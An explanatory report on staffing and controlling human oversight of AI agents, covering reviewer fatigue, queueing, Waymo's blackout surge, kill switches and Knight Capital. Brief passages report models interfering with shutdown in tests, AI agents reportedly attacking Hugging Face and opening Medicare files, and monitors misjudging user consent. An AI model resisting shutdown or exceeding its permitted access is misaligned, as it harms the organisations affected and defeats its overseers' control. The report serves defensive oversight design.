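Hiring and lending decisions lack the clear right answer that code has, so a reviewer may follow a discriminatory recommendation without anything visibly going wrong. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. One group decided alone, another had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The experimenters told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants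 were equally likely to follow either AI, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination.

Tiredness does not explain this well, because participants made only 12 choices. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant performed, and in later interviews they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Some of them probably followed the biased advice knowingly. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Other participants overrode it in line with their own preferences, so a higher override rate would not have meant fairer decisions here. Participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override, which rest and better screen design cannot provide.

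*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a résumé-screening experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people worked with simulated AI systems biased toward candidates of a certain race. The participants followed the systems' recommendations up to 90% of the time. *BiasLab* (2026), apparently reporting the same experiment, adds that people working without AI chose candidates across groups at equal rates, which suggests that the participants' racial preference came from the AI.

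By contrast, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that an AI's candidate recommendations were fairer after recruiters reviewed them. On a measure of gender fairness where higher is fairer, the recommendations scored at most 0.699 alone and 0.791 after review. Recruiters who searched by hand without recommendations scored 0.813, and the fairest results came from manual searches that recruiters made after inspecting the AI's list. The results may differ from those of the experiments because these recruiters could look for other candidates, while the experiments' participants had to choose from the options they were shown. This is a reason to put real alternatives on the clerk's screen.

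### A model of limited attention

Sending more actions to a reviewer catches more dangerous ones only while the reviewer is still reading them. Turan (2026) modelled this trade-off in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. He labelled 125 actions of a coding agent, most deliberately hard to judge, as safe (42), needing approval (52) or forbidden (31). Fixed rules scored the risk of clear cases, a language model scored ambiguous ones from 0 to 100, and actions that scored at or above a chosen threshold went to a reviewer.

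He had labelled the actions himself, so he checked how debatable his labels were. Language models playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer labelled the same actions. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. The models stood in for human reviewers, whose level of agreement may be quite different.

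The reviewer in the main simulation is a formula:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 actions catches every dangerous action up to the 25th, 80% at the 35th, and 20% from the 65th onwards. If this reviewer checks all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones get through. Escalating only the riskiest 64%, the best share at this capacity, reduces that to 42%, even though some dangerous actions then pass without any review. With a capacity of 50, the best share to escalate rises to 72%, and 22% of the dangerous actions get through, compared with 39% if the reviewer checks everything.

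Turan assumed this fatigue curve and did not fit it to any data about people. He acknowledges that if reliability falls steeply enough with load, it follows almost automatically that escalating everything is a mistake. He claims only the shape of the result, not the levels, which would not carry over to invoices anyway because two-thirds of his actions were dangerous and only one payment in 200 is wrong. He also limits the argument to matters of judgement. Where the truth eventually becomes known, as with bank fraud, he would measure the person and the machine against it and use the better one.

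The formula also leaves out any recovery of attention. By the same arithmetic, five fresh reviewers checking 25 actions each would catch every dangerous one. The model is therefore an argument against giving one person a long queue, and a company can respond by shortening the queue or hiring more reviewers. In Turan's model, a fresh reviewer catches everything, while Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early in a session.

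### Comparing the remedies

People are better at judging some things than others, so it helps to have **fewer and better approval points**. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual commands but 39% of the agent's plans. Some of those rejections are surely matters of taste, but they show that people read plans. However, an agent may depart from its plan. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do, which is safe only if other software enforces the plan's limits. The invoice company could require approval for new payees and changed bank details and let routine bills through, but then nobody would see a duplicate invoice from a supplier it has used for years.

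**Batch review** could catch that duplicate. The agent prepares a day's payments and a clerk reviews them together, sorted by supplier, so two bills for the same order appear next to each other. This works only for actions that can wait. One click may also release 200 payments, and if the batch arrives ten minutes before the bank's cut-off, the clerk will probably approve it without checking it properly.

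For payments too small to review in advance, the company can **check a sample afterwards**. Its 1,400 unreviewed payments a day contain about seven errors. A 5% sample has roughly a 30% chance of including at least one, even if the person checking misses nothing. Sampling will reveal a persistent fault within days, but it can't stop a payment and will usually miss a one-off error.

A **second reviewer** catches fewer additional errors when both reviewers tend to miss the same ones. If each independently missed 20% of errors, both would miss only 4%, but misses are seldom independent. In Anthropic's experiment, a second model also judged the commands that the testers saw, and it let 116 of them through. The testers caught six of those, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that the model blocked. Two clerks who read the same misleading summary will probably make the same mistake, and each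 may rely on the other to have checked. A second reviewer adds more if she uses different evidence, for example by phoning the supplier while her colleague compares the documents.

**Automated pre-screening** had the best results in that experiment. The second model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not fall as sessions grew longer. Results were weaker in Anthropic's earlier test on real cases, where the screen missed 17% of 52 actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It might, for instance, take a request to tidy up a code change as permission to overwrite shared work. Whether the user consented is a good question to escalate, because a person can often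 settle it in a few seconds.

The screen also has to be tuned, and the setting determines how much people have to review. Anthropic's fast first check missed 6.6% of those actions and flagged 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding a slower check of the flagged actions cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Out of 10,000 harmless actions, reviewers would see 850 after the first check alone and 40 after both. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with the screen for high-stakes changes to infrastructure.

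A good screen also brings back Bainbridge's problem, because the clerks would see only rare and difficult payments, after months without handling ordinary ones. To keep them able to judge the difficult payments, the company would have to set aside some ordinary invoices for them to match by hand, which would take up part of the time the screen saves.

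## Working out how many people are needed

To work out how many staff an agent needs, a company has to know how often the agent needs a person and how long that person takes each time. Robotics researchers had the same problem earlier, when they wanted to know how many robots one operator could control.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of agents that one person can supervise:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

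Neglect time (NT) is how long an agent runs unattended, and interaction time (IT) is how long each intervention takes. If an agent runs for 27 minutes and then needs a person for 3 minutes, each cycle lasts 30 minutes, so one person can supervise 30 / 3 = 10 such agents.

The idea goes back to Olsen and Wood, who proposed, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), that the best number of robots for one user was roughly the time a robot works alone divided by the time it needs from its user. In their simulated search task, the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, and they suspected that this figure depended heavily on the task. The figure does seem to vary a lot. *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out (the number of robots one person can handle) of 2.30 for search-and-rescue robots that could plan and 1.66 for those that couldn't. The timings in *FleetScape*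 (2026), a study of inspection drones, imply that one pilot could handle roughly nine to twelve drones.

Neglect tolerance (NT) is easy to overestimate for AI agents. *Human-Robot Interaction using VAHR* (2023) defines it as the time from an operator's command until the robot's performance drops notably. If an AI agent goes wrong after five minutes but doesn't ask for help for another 22, a company that measures NT by requests for help would record 27 minutes instead of five.

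Even with a correct NT, fan-out is only an upper limit. *Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023) instead calculates the minimum number of robot arms that will keep one operator constantly busy, which is 1 + R_H / R_T, where R_H is the rate at which the person finishes tasks and R_T is the rate at which one robot produces new ones. If the person takes 3 minutes to finish a task and a robot takes 27 minutes to produce one, the minimum is 1 + 27/3, or ten again. A person who supervises ten of these agents therefore has no free time, and she can keep up only if the agents need attention one at a time.

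Several agents can need help at once, so some have to wait. Suppose running and intervention times vary randomly around their averages (exponentially, the usual textbook assumption). An agent that needs help then waits about six minutes for its three-minute intervention to start, and on average only seven or eight of the ten agents are working. If the person supervises seven agents instead of ten, the wait falls to about three minutes. Later versions of the formula add the waiting time to IT, so a three-minute wait reduces the fan-out to 1 + 27 / (3 + 3), or 5.5. This is cautious, because a waiting agent doesn't occupy the person.

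Switching between agents also takes time, because the person has to recall what the agent was doing and find out what it has done since. *FleetScape* allows pilots five seconds to take in a drone's situation, but someone who returns to an agent in the middle of a supplier dispute has more to read. If catching up takes a minute, IT rises from 3 minutes to 4 and the fan-out falls from 10 to 7.75.

### The invoice company's clerks

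The invoice company has one agent that produces a stream of payments, so it's simpler to count hours of work. Its 600 daily reviews take five minutes each, or 50 hours in total. Seven clerks working eight hours a day could barely cover that if they did nothing else. If they spend 70% of their time on reviews, each contributes 5.6 hours a day, and the company needs nine clerks.

The other 30% covers phone calls to suppliers, breaks and catching up after busy spells. The 70% is a planning assumption, and the right figure depends on the work. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) uses a model in which operators perceive and respond fastest at a certain level of utilisation, the fraction of time they are busy, and it schedules rest periods to keep them near that level. Nine is the number of clerks needed at their desks. If each is away for 15% of working days, the company has to employ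 eleven.

Delay rises steeply as utilisation approaches 100%. In the simplest queueing model, one clerk handles cases that arrive at random and take a varying amount of time, and

average wait = average review time × u / (1 − u)

where u is her utilisation. With five-minute reviews, the average wait is about 12 minutes at 70%, 45 minutes at 90% and 95 minutes at 95%. The reason is that the clerk can't store her idle minutes. When no cases arrive for a quarter of an hour, she loses that time for good, and when four arrive together she can catch up only in whatever slack comes afterwards. At 95% she has three minutes of slack an hour.

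Clerks who share one queue do much better, because somebody is usually free. Nine clerks can complete 108 reviews an hour and normally receive 75 requests. Under the same assumptions, the average wait is 26 seconds. But if requests double for an hour, 150 arrive, the clerks finish 108, and 42 are left waiting. Once arrivals return to normal, the clerks have 33 reviews an hour to spare, so clearing the backlog takes about 76 minutes. A payment that joins the queue when it is longest waits about 23 minutes.

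| Clerks at work | Utilisation | Average wait on a normal day | Cases waiting after a doubled hour | Time to clear them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 89% | 4.7 minutes | 66 | 7 hours 20 minutes |
| 8 | 78% | 1.2 minutes | 54 | 2 hours 34 minutes |
| 9 | 69% | 26 seconds | 42 | 76 minutes |
| 10 | 63% | 10 seconds | 30 | 40 minutes |
| 12 | 52% | 2 seconds | 6 | 5 minutes |

On a normal day, a manager would hardly notice the difference between seven clerks and nine. But after one bad hour, seven clerks would need almost another full day to catch up, and payments would miss the bank's cut-off.

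The waits on a normal day also depend on the assumption that cases arrive independently of each other. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one operator helping ten robots would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the robots' task. It adds that these averages don't limit how many alerts can occur at once or how long the waits can be. All ten robots could stop at once even if the operator is free 70% of the time.

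### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, is the best-documented case. Its cars drive themselves, but in unclear situations the software can send a question to a remote assistant and may reject the advice it receives. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one assistant for about 43 vehicles.

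In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo said that its assistants wait in a shared pool rather than watching particular cars, usually answer within seconds and then return to the pool. The software passes each request to someone certified for that type, so the pool for any one type of request may be smaller than 70. Waymo sets staffing from records of requests by city and time of day, and from forecasts of trips and mileage.

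The ratio of 43 to 1 isn't a fan-out, because nobody outside the company knows how often the cars ask for help. If each answer took 30 seconds, one person could keep up with 43 cars as long as each asked no more than about once every 21 minutes. But Senator Edward J. Markey's office reports in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that all seven driverless vehicle companies the senator questioned, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

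On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) described what followed in a filing to California's utilities regulator. The first signals failed at around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars waited at intersections for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

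Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area, and the company logged 1,593 stops there of two minutes or more. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Some cars must have stopped more than once, as The Voice of San Francisco noted, so the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) confused stops with vehicles when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled.

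Most of these cars were working as Waymo had designed them. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

This was hard to predict from the figures for a normal day. Waymo told Markey that the software settles the vast majority of its own requests before an assistant answers, so most questions normally take little staff time. At dark intersections, the cars that had asked for confirmation waited for it. They all ran the same software and met the same unusual condition on the same evening, so when one car asked for help, hundreds of others were more likely to be asking too. A larger pool of assistants helps when many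 requests happen to arrive together by chance, but it helps much less when they all have one cause. Even if 70 assistants were on duty that evening and all of them had handled requests from San Francisco, there would have been one for every 12 cars that entered the area.

Waymo's phone line for first responders failed at the same time. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. According to SFCTA, Waymo told a hearing in March that the surge in requests had also caused the delays on this line. SFCTA counted at least three cars that hindered emergency services, including one that delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. A California law now requires such lines to connect callers to a person within 30 seconds, a limit that companies can't meet by staffing for the average hour.

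Waymo's remedies mostly reduce the number of questions its cars send to remote assistants. An alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and Waymo can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. The company had introduced the confirmation rule out of caution when its fleet was small and had not adjusted it as the fleet grew. With fewer questions, the cars cross more dark intersections without human confirmation. That may be safer, since a stationary car can block an ambulance and the assistants also make mistakes. Markey's report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

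Waymo also told the hearing that it can add assistants when demand rises, but KQED reports that it gave no figure for the extra staff it had hired for surges. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. At February's ratio, 20,000 vehicles would require about 470 assistants on duty. Waymo expects to need proportionally fewer because its cars request help less and less often per mile. This is plausible for ordinary traffic, but it gives little indication of how many assistants Waymo will need the next time an event confuses every car in a city at once.

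The invoice company could also face a sudden surge in reviews. Suppose a large bank renumbers its accounts, and every payment fails the check against the list of approved account numbers. All 250 payments an hour would then go to the clerks, who can review 108. Keeping up would take 21 clerks, which would be wasteful for one bad day a year. The company can instead let payments wait, since a delayed payment doesn't block traffic as a stopped car does, and have the clerks start with those due that day. It should also decide beforehand how long the queue may get before the agent stops adding to it. Waymo took almost an hour to suspend its service after requests surged, partly because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations.

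### How much review an agent generates

These calculations start from the 600 reviews a day, a number that depends on more about the agent than its accuracy. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits. In one type of case, the agent had to work out from a patient's records whether acute kidney injury had developed within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and its confidence in it. The researchers, most of them at the data company Scale AI, then looked for the cheapest rule for sending some verdicts to a clinician while ensuring that the clinician and agent together met a required level of reliability. They chose the rule on one set of cases and tested it on another.

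GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases on its own and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. GPT-5.4 qualified at 76% reliability when people reviewed 39.2% of its cases, and Sonnet 5 when they reviewed 29.6%. Presumably Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its verdicts were wrong, so clinicians spent less time reviewing correct ones. If the invoice company's agents differed by as much, one would send 784 of the day's 2,000 payments to the clerks and the other 592. At 70% utilisation, the company would need twelve clerks for the first agent and nine for the second, even though the first would be slightly more accurate on its own.

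The target of 76% is low, since it accepts a wrong result in almost a quarter of cases. The 39.2% review rate for GPT-5.4 also seems high for that target, because a perfect reviewer who checked that share of cases at random would correct enough errors to reach about 83%. The gap suggests that the simulated reviewers make mistakes, that the statistical test requires a wide margin, or both. A company should therefore use the method but calculate its own percentages, using its own cases and a realistic estimate of how many errors its reviewers catch.

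Demand also grows after deployment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output meant merged pull requests, which are code changes added to the product, normally after colleagues have reviewed them. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

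By April 2026 each active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The company's total volume had grown 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The median pull request had also grown, from 35 changed lines to 61.

In a textbook queue, that would make the wait keep growing, but here the company reviewed less. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without commenting roughly doubled.

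He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and AI-written changes did not lead to noticeably more bug fixes in the following two weeks. But they warn that these measures miss defects nobody has found yet and code that will be hard to maintain. The study also covered only one company, where developers had unlimited AI tools and chose when to adopt them. Much of the lost review may still have been unnecessary.

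Broader data, covering code from 224 organisations in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), point in a similar direction, though less clearly. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces. That gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", the group with the strongest signs of automation, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents came into use, so automation can explain at most part of the difference between them and everyone else.

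At the invoice company, nobody can skip a review in this way, because the bank releases larger payments only from a clerk's login. Clerks can still rush their reviews, though. If daily reviews rose from 600 to 1,200 and the company hired nobody, the same nine people could keep up by spending two and a half minutes on each payment instead of five.

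## Stopping an agent and repairing what it did

Careful review of individual payments can still miss a fault that shows up only across many of them. Suppose the invoice agent starts paying last week's bills again after a software update. Every supplier is genuine, every account is on the approved list, and every invoice matches an order and a delivery note. The payment software doesn't detect the repeats, because the agent writes a new request each time. The agent works at its usual speed, so the total stays below the hourly cap. The clerks release the larger payments as usual, so the company still has to notice the fault and stop the agent.

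### Six ways to stop an agent

On 20 August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on running autonomous agents. Formal guidance will replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC recommends that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately (quoted in Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*). It adds that ending the agent's process may not be enough, and that an organisation may also need to restrict the agent's network access quickly and cut its connection to the underlying model.

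This is because an agent doesn't run in one place. The model is usually in a provider's data centre, the software that directs it is on the company's server or in a vendor's cloud, and the effects appear in a mailbox, a database or a bank. The table lists the places where someone can intervene, from the narrowest stop to the widest. The speeds are rough and vary between products.

| Stop | Who controls it | How fast it acts | What it leaves running | What else it interrupts |
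| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancel one action | A clerk, until the bank sends the money | Seconds | The agent, which may try again | Nothing |
| Pause the agent | The company, through the agent's software | Often when the current step ends | The agent's logins, and jobs it has passed to other software | The agent's correct work |
| Revoke its credentials | The staff who manage logins, and the bank | Seconds to hours | The agent, and payments the bank has already accepted | Anything that shares the login |
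| Block its tools or network | The network staff or the tool's owner | Seconds to minutes | The agent, and whatever it can reach on its own machine | Other software on the same connection |
| Suspend the model service | The provider, or the company by cancelling its access key | Seconds for new requests | Ordinary software around the model, including scheduled payments | Every agent that uses the same key |
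| Cut computing power | Whoever runs the machine | Seconds, once somebody reaches the control | Copies on other machines | Everything else on that machine |

A pause works only if the agent's software carries it out. In some controlled tests, models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so a stop control has to be somewhere the agent can't reach or change it. A bank that refuses the agent's payments meets this standard better than a pause button inside the agent's own program. For milder problems, the company can reduce the agent's independence instead of pausing it. Carl Heaton, a technology consultant, describes autonomy as "a dial" in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (2026). The invoice agent could go from paying small bills alone to preparing all bills for a clerk, although the clerks couldn't keep up with 250 an hour for long.

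Revoking credentials can take longer than it seems. The NCSC's list of credentials includes access keys, permissions that let one program use another, and open sessions, which may keep working after a password is disabled. The invoice agent's login lasts one working day, so if the bank checks it only when the session begins, the agent could go on paying until evening. *Joint agency AI guidance*, a personal blog post on jcmunera.pages.dev, recommends being able to revoke an agent's identity instantly in every system that accepts it, rather than waiting for the next scheduled change of credentials. To keep credentials from the agent, the NCSC suggests a proxy, a separate program between the agent and the outside world that adds the credential to each request. This can also bring revocation close to instant, because staff can remove the credential in one place.

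Blocking the network is easier if the company has followed the NCSC's advice to deny all connections except those on a list. Somebody can then cut the agent off from the bank by deleting the bank's address from the list. The agent can still use every other address on the list, including the mail server, so it could keep sending suppliers confirmations of payments that it can no longer make.

Who can suspend the model depends on where it runs. At the strictest of the NCSC's four levels of network restriction, the agent has no external network access and uses a locally hosted model, which the company can switch off itself. A company that uses an outside provider can cancel its own access key, but it can't make the provider act quickly. Some agent software switches to a second provider's model when the first stops responding, so suspending one model doesn't stop the agent.

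Summer Yue used the widest stop in the table when she killed the processes on her Mac mini. It worked because she had one machine and could run to it. In a data centre, management software often restarts failed programs automatically, so the agent's process may return seconds after someone kills it. A sudden stop can also leave a record half written and erase the contents of the machine's memory, which investigators may want.

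A wider stop can miss actions that a narrower one would prevent. For example, a payment scheduled for 16:00 will still go out after the model is switched off, unless the bank refuses it. The invoice company should therefore block payments at the bank first, because all the money leaves from there, and then pause the agent and save its logs.

### Time to stop

Time to stop runs from the first harmful action to the moment when no further action takes effect. It has three parts:

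time to stop = detection + decision + execution

Suppose the invoice company sends instant transfers. A clerk notices after 8 minutes that she has already released the same bill. The agent's owner needs 3 minutes to look at the accounts and agree to a stop, and the bank takes 1 minute to block the agent's login. At 250 payments an hour, the agent sends 50 repeated payments in those 12 minutes. At an average of €1,500 each, they total €75,000.

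Each minute costs €6,250, so a bank that blocked the login instantly would save only €6,250, while halving the detection time would save €25,000. If the clerks had recognised all the larger repeats, they would have held back 15 of the 50 payments, worth €60,000. The other 35 were too small to need a clerk's release.

The time spent deciding is the part of the delay most likely to grow. If the owner is at lunch and nobody else may stop the agent, the decision can take 40 minutes instead of 3, which raises the loss to about €306,000. Harshil Parikh of Checkmarx, a software security company, says in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* that someone must be able to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting". His company sells products in this area, but following the advice costs nothing. The invoice company could let any clerk stop the agent but only the owner restart it,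 because a mistaken stop usually costs much less than a mistaken restart.

The clerk also has to be willing to intervene. Advice in New Business, which seems to reprint an earlier NCSC post, recommends that the people responsible for an agent should be "empowered and incentivised to intervene". A clerk whose manager complained about her last false alarm will probably look for more proof next time, and each minute of delay costs €6,250.

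At night there may be nobody to notice a problem or decide whether to stop the agent. If the agent paid last week's bills again from 22:00 until staff arrived at 08:00, it would send about 1,750 small payments worth €750,000, while the larger ones would wait for a clerk. The NCSC suggests that organisations first run agents during office hours, then add nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

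A company can also delay the agent's actions. If the invoice company held every payment for an hour before the bank sent it, a stop that took 12 minutes could still prevent all 50, provided it also cancelled the payments already waiting. An hour hardly matters for a bill due in 30 days, but a company can't use this delay where people expect an immediate effect, as in share trading.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

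On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost control of SMARS, automated software that split customers' share orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. SMARS contained no AI model. This account comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

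Knight was installing new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began that day. A technician failed to install it on one of eight servers, and no colleague checked the work. The old code on that server included a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter this function used to detect when an order was complete, and had not tested the function afterwards. The new code reused the signal that had once switched the old function on. When orders carrying that signal reached the eighth server, the old function began sending trades and did not stop when the orders were filled.

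SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted share purchases and about $3.15 billion of unintended sales. It ultimately lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of the fault.

Knight had a chance to detect the problem before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, its systems sent staff 97 automated emails that named SMARS and described an error in the old function. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, staff generally didn't read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

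Soon after the market opened, senior staff saw a large volume of shares building up in one account. The SEC doesn't divide the 45 minutes into detection, decision and execution, but staff seem to have spent most of the time looking for the cause while SMARS kept trading. The account collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where these came from. The monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy and didn't show each account's limits. Knight had no procedure for an incident like this.

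One attempted repair made the problem worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, not knowing that the earlier version contained the fault, and those servers began running the old function too. Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have stopped the trading before anyone had diagnosed the fault, and the SEC concluded that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

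Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. Connecting it could have helped, because the unwanted positions passed $2 million in less than a second if they grew at a steady rate. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies.

Knight had an earlier trading accident in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly quoted prices from test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could send bad orders, and the SEC criticised it for preventing only "the exact problem at hand". In 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

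### Automatic triggers and false stops

No person could have stopped SMARS within a second, but an automatic trigger could have. A trigger can be based on the **rate** of actions, such as payments per minute; their **value**, as with the invoice company's caps; or **anomalies**, meaning departures from the usual pattern. Rate and value triggers are simple to set and test, but they can't detect an agent that repeats old payments at normal speed. The company needs an anomaly trigger to detect that.

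Suppose the software checks payments in batches of ten and stops the agent when at least three in a batch match the supplier and amount of a payment from the previous 30 days. In ordinary business, 2% of payments match, because some suppliers charge the same fee every month. If matches occur independently, the chance of at least three in a batch is about 0.09%. With 200 batches a day, this causes a false stop about once every six working days. Requiring at least four matches reduces false stops to about one every 164 working days.

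When the agent does start repeating payments, the three-match trigger stops it after at most five, and the four-match trigger after at most seven. The gap is widest when the repeats begin with three places left in a batch, because the three-match trigger then stops the agent after three payments and the four-match trigger after seven. The three-match trigger therefore saves at most four payments, or about €6,000, per fault. If each false stop lasts half an hour and delays 125 payments, at a generous €50 each, the three-match trigger costs about €1,040 a day more in false stops. Even at the largest saving, it would pay for itself only if the agent had a real fault of this kind about every six working days, and an agent that fails that often should not be in use.

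Both settings let far fewer payments through than the clerk and the owner, who let through 50. But matches don't occur independently in practice. On the first of the month, when rents and subscriptions fall due, perhaps 20% of payments would match an earlier one. About 24 of that day's 200 batches would then reach four matches, and staff who had to restart the agent 24 times would soon switch the trigger off.

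The company can avoid most of this by having the software hold each matching payment for a clerk and stop the agent only if a batch contains four matches and the calendar doesn't explain them. A needless hold delays one payment rather than the 125 that a needless stop delays.

The NCSC recommends a similar order for cyber defence, where an automated response can also break working systems. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon of the NCSC suggests estimating the risk of each defensive action and automating the least risky first, which are often those that only advise a person. He also says more research is needed on proving that "low risk" actions really are low risk. Holding an agent's payment is easy to justify automating, but an automatic trigger probably shouldn't cut off a machine that also runs the company's payroll.

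### Two agent incidents that OpenAI discovered late

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on 20 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI made this finding nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended, and then moved to contain the agents.

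The other case took longer. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* mentions that an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website in June 2026. The agent reportedly opened files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI reportedly learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. If these dates are right, the government learned of the hack 12 weeks after it happened and at least ten days after OpenAI did.

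A faster stop control would have made little difference to either timeline, because detection took almost all the time. The harm occurred on other organisations' systems, and in the Hugging Face case the victim announced the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its agents. The NCSC advises organisations to make their agents' activity easy for outsiders to attribute, for example by adding identifying information to outgoing messages. A victim can then report the agent to someone who can stop it. The invoice company, for example, could print on every payment notice the phone number of a clerk with authority to stop the agent.

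Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said in a statement responding to the summer's incidents that detection after the fact "will not be enough". Stopping an agent cannot undo a disclosure, so for confidential files, limiting what the agent can reach matters more than stopping it quickly.

### Whether one switch could do the job

In TechRadar's report, Richard Wainwright of Okta, which sells login and identity software, says everyone wants a "big red button" for rogue AI agents. He hopes lawmakers will consider kill switches for critical infrastructure as part of a British cyber-security bill. Critics reply that no single switch exists, and the table of stops supports them. Different organisations control the model, the machine, the login and the bank connection. A provider can suspend the model on its own servers but not a downloaded copy. An agent may also have started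 other agents elsewhere that keep working after it stops.

A single switch that could stop every agent would be dangerous, even if somebody could build it. An attacker who gained control of it could halt hospitals, banks and warehouses together. Its owner would also hesitate to use it when one agent made duplicate payments, since stopping every agent would cost far more than the fault. And if the switch failed, it would fail for everyone who relied on it.

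A company could still have a single button for stopping its own agent, although the critics are right about a universal switch. A clerk who discovers a fault shouldn't have to remember several procedures and call several departments. Pressing the button could remove the agent's credentials from the proxy, close its network connections, pause its software, call the owner and instruct the bank to refuse its payments. Each step would work independently, and the clerk would see which ones had succeeded.

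Several layers help only if they fail for different reasons. If two stops each fail 5% of the time, independently, both fail in 1 case in 400. But if both need the company's login system, both fail when it is down. The bank should therefore also accept a stop by telephone from a known member of staff, even when the company's network is unavailable.

*Setting up an AI agent correctly part 2*, from the accountancy body ICAEW, recommends a control in the infrastructure that immediately removes the agent's access to company systems, for use "as a last resort". It also recommends building the ability to stop an agent and reverse its actions into the everyday workflow. This division seems right because staff can use the workflow stop often, with little disruption, and remove the agent's access only when they don't know what is wrong or the workflow stop has failed.

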